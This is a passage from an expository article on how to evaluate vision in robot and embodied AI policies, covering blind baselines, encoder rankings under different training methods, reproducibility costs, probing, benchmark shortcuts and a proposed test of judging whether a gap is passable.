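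The policies did use their images, since success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues turned every image black. When they blacked out only the scene camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. But a policy can depend completely on its images and still use them only to recognise a familiar layout.

Newer systems have recovered much of the loss. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy with 87.8% overall success under the seven LIBERO-Plus changes, though the policy still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements. π0 averages about 56% over the same changes. GPT-6 Astra's score on LIBERO-PRO was nearly perfect, but it had help judging positions. The ordinary LIBERO score would not have shown most of this progress, since ΔWAM's policy is only four points ahead of π0 on unchanged tasks.

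Some LIBERO tasks don't need a detailed image. *Patch Policy* (2026) compares policies that receive every patch from a frozen encoder with policies that receive only an average of the patches. On the LIBERO tasks it used, both kinds succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials. On a cube-arranging benchmark, the policies with the average put about 0.2 cubes in place per trial, while those with every patch put about 1.7. An encoder that loses fine spatial detail would therefore score well on these LIBERO tasks but poorly on the cube benchmark.

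### When a new policy changes the ranking

Comparisons of encoders usually hold the policy constant, as HIVE-Bench does, but the result may still depend on which policy the researchers chose. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, tested 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks with three ways of training the policy:

- In imitation, the policy copies demonstrations.
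- In reinforcement learning, the simulator calculates its rewards.
- With a visual reward, it also learns by trial, but it earns more when the encoder's output for its own camera images resembles the output for an expert's.

R3M ranked first with imitation learning and second to last with the visual reward. Reinforcement learning gave no stable ranking. When Hu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning runs with new random starting points, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points, even though each result combined six runs.

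The visual reward also produced the best evidence so far that classification accuracy can predict success at embodied tasks. Among the encoders trained on ImageNet photographs, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with success. This makes sense, because both depend on whether similar scenes get similar numbers. One encoder scored very low on both measures, which probably strengthens the correlation. With imitation, success depended on how well a linear probe could read the positions of the objects and the robot. In one simulated kitchen, the correlation between the probe's error and success was −0.78. The best quick test of an encoder therefore depends on how the robot will learn.

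In *Patch Policy*, by contrast, five encoders ranked in much the same order under two policy designs, with DINOv2 and WebSSL, both trained without labels, at the top. However, both designs learn by imitation and receive the same patches. A ranking probably carries over between similar policies but may not hold under a different kind of training.

The amount of training data can also change the ranking of vision models. On HIVE-Bench, DINOv3 scored higher than SigLIP2 with 50 demonstrations per tabletop task, but SigLIP2 gained 35 points and overtook it when the number rose to 500.

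### The cost of running a test twice

Repeating the experiment could make the rankings more stable, but it takes a lot of compute. Based on the time per training step that Liang and colleagues report, training one policy for each of their 20 encoders on the kitchen tasks takes about 400 hours in total on four graphics processors. That covers only one run per encoder, and their repeated runs with DINOv2 differed by as much as four points.

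Testing the finished policy takes additional work. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a LIBERO-PRO protocol with four sets of tasks, four kinds of change and 200 trials for each combination, or 3,200 trials per policy. Some researchers reasonably reduce this work by running fewer trials. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus, with one trial for each of 1,506 tasks.

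A second laboratory may get a different score even without retraining the model. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, downloaded three published navigation policies and ran them again on R2R-CE. Most of the scores were close to the published ones, and the largest difference was 3.81 points. The differences still erased JanusVLN's lead over RynnBrain-Nav. Their published success rates were 60.5% and 58.6%, but both succeeded on 57.3% of routes in the new runs. Li, Kang and colleagues suspect that the scores changed because of small differences in how the software prepares images, handles collisions or decides to stop, which can add up over a route.

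Results from real robots are even harder to interpret because the samples are small. A robot does one trial at a time, and a person may have to reset the scene after each one. In *Patch Policy*'s cable-insertion test, the policy that used all the patches succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the one that used a single summary succeeded in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Controls that isolate vision

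Supporters of embodied tests can answer most of these objections with better experiments. The simplest is to report a blind score for every task. Blacking out a trained policy's images, as Fei and colleagues did, shows whether that policy uses its cameras, while training a new policy without images, as Wijmans and colleagues did, shows whether the task requires them. Point-goal navigation requires little vision, even though an agent trained with a camera may fail without it.

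It also helps to measure the other extreme by giving the system perfect visual information. Shan and colleagues gave a robot arm the correct outline of its target, so the remaining failures had nothing to do with finding the object. An ordinary score of 60% is much easier to interpret if the task's blind score is known to be 20% and its perfect-information score 90%.

Researchers can compare encoders by changing only the encoder. *HARP-VLA* (2026) does so on 18 RLBench tasks, with 1,350 trials for each encoder. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) does the same on a real robot arm. Hu and colleagues' results suggest repeating the comparison with at least one other way of training the policy. Outsiders can't replace the encoder of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, so they can only change its visual input.

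In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the part of some robots that predicts what will happen next. Only 11 of the 160 benchmarks they surveyed explicitly compare systems built around such predictions with systems that act directly. Without a matched comparison, a high success rate can't show that the predictions helped.

Controlled changes of camera, light and object position are more informative when two policies face the same altered scenes. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* tests a new training method on two base models. When the camera was moved, the retrained version of one model succeeded in 71 scenes where the original failed, and failed in nine where the original succeeded. For the other model, the figures were 31 and 28, so the method hardly helped it with viewpoint. That model improved most on scenes with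 new starting poses. Two similar improvements in the overall score can therefore have different causes.

Researchers can also pause a simulator at any moment during the task, ask the model how far away the mug is or whether the gripper is touching it, and compare the answer with the true state. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. As an agent moves around a simulated home, the paper's program records the agent's views and the true positions of the objects, and generates questions such as whether the red table is visible from where the agent stands.

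Researchers can't question a policy that doesn't use language, but they can probe its encoder. Liang and colleagues probed five encoders before and after fine-tuning them on the tabletop tasks. After fine-tuning, all five policies were more successful, and the robot's own pose was easier to read from every encoder, but the positions of objects were harder to read from four of the five. A policy's success rate can evidently rise while its encoder loses some visual information, and the success rate alone wouldn't show that loss.

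Finally, designers can hide something the robot must find by looking, such as the mouth of a vase behind a flower. They can then record whether the robot moved a camera to see the mouth and whether the flower went in. VABench's comparison of chosen and fixed views shows how much the choice of view can matter.

### Shortcuts in passive tests

Passive tests also have shortcuts. Simple filters did well on Caltech101, and a model could answer many of MMMU's questions without the pictures. Passive and embodied tests are more usefully compared by how hard their shortcuts are to find and remove.

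Shortcuts are easier to find in a passive test, because anyone with the dataset can quickly rerun the questions without the pictures. In an embodied test, a fair blind baseline may need a new policy and days of training. Such a test also has more possible sources of shortcuts, including the position sensor, the joint readings, the list of permitted moves and memorised movements.

Shortcuts are often easier to remove in a simulator than in a set of photographs. A program can move the salad dressing, record its exact new position and leave everything else unchanged. Barbu and colleagues had to collect and check tens of thousands of new photographs to break the link between objects and their usual surroundings. Tests on real robots mostly lack the simulator's advantage.

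A simulator can also produce still images, and a passive test made from them is easy to check and correct. If an ability doesn't depend on acting, it is usually better to test it this way.

### A test of one ability

Judging whether a gap is wide enough to pass through is one ability that matters for action and that researchers can isolate. Suppose a simulated robot 50 cm wide faces two panels with a gap between them, and a longer route leads around the side. The gap is either 40 or 60 cm wide, and either two or three metres away. The model looks at the scene and chooses the gap or the detour. The trial ends there, so the model can't find the answer by bumping into a panel, and its steering skill doesn't matter.

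With the same camera as in the earlier example of the two mugs (f = 500 pixels), the gap has these widths in the image:

| | 2 metres away | 3 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm gap (too narrow) | 100 pixels | 67 pixels |
| 60 cm gap (wide enough) | 150 pixels | 100 pixels |

If the four combinations are equally common, a model that uses only the distance will be right half the time. A model that uses only the width in the image can be right at most 75% of the time, because two of the four gaps look equally wide. To score higher, a model has to combine distance and width. With 200 trials, chance typically moves a score of 75% by about three points, so a score of 85% would be good evidence that the model combines them.

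The designer should vary the colours, textures and lighting at random, and run five other versions of the test. In the first, the images are black. In the second, the model receives the width of the gap in words. In the third, the camera is higher. In the fourth, the model answers "Would you fit?" without having to choose a route. In the fifth, the robot can step sideways before it chooses.

| Result | What it would show |
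|---|---|
| About 50% with images, nearly 100% with the width in words | The model knows what to do with the width but can't judge it by sight |
| Poor even with the width in words | The problem is in its reasoning or the commands, so the test reveals nothing about its sight |
| Well above 50% with black images | The scenes contain a pattern that the designer has to remove |
| About 75%, with most errors on one of the 100-pixel gaps | The model judges by size in the image and ignores distance |
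| High at first, much lower with the raised camera | It has learned what passable gaps look like from one height |
| Right in words, wrong in its choice of route | It has the information but doesn't act on it |
| Wrong in words, right in its choice of route | A spoken test would underestimate it, as it would have underestimated the patient DF |
| Right only after stepping sideways | It needs more than one view, so a test with one photograph would underestimate it |

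The designer should also change the robot's body. A model told that the robot is now only 30 cm wide should choose every gap. If it still avoids the 40 cm gaps, it has learned a general rule about gaps and isn't accounting for what this robot can fit through.

When stepping sideways helps, the designer can test why by recording the images from those trials and giving them, along with the distance between the viewpoints, to a fresh copy of the model that can't move. If the copy does equally well, the benefit came from having more views. If it does worse, part of the benefit came from choosing the views.
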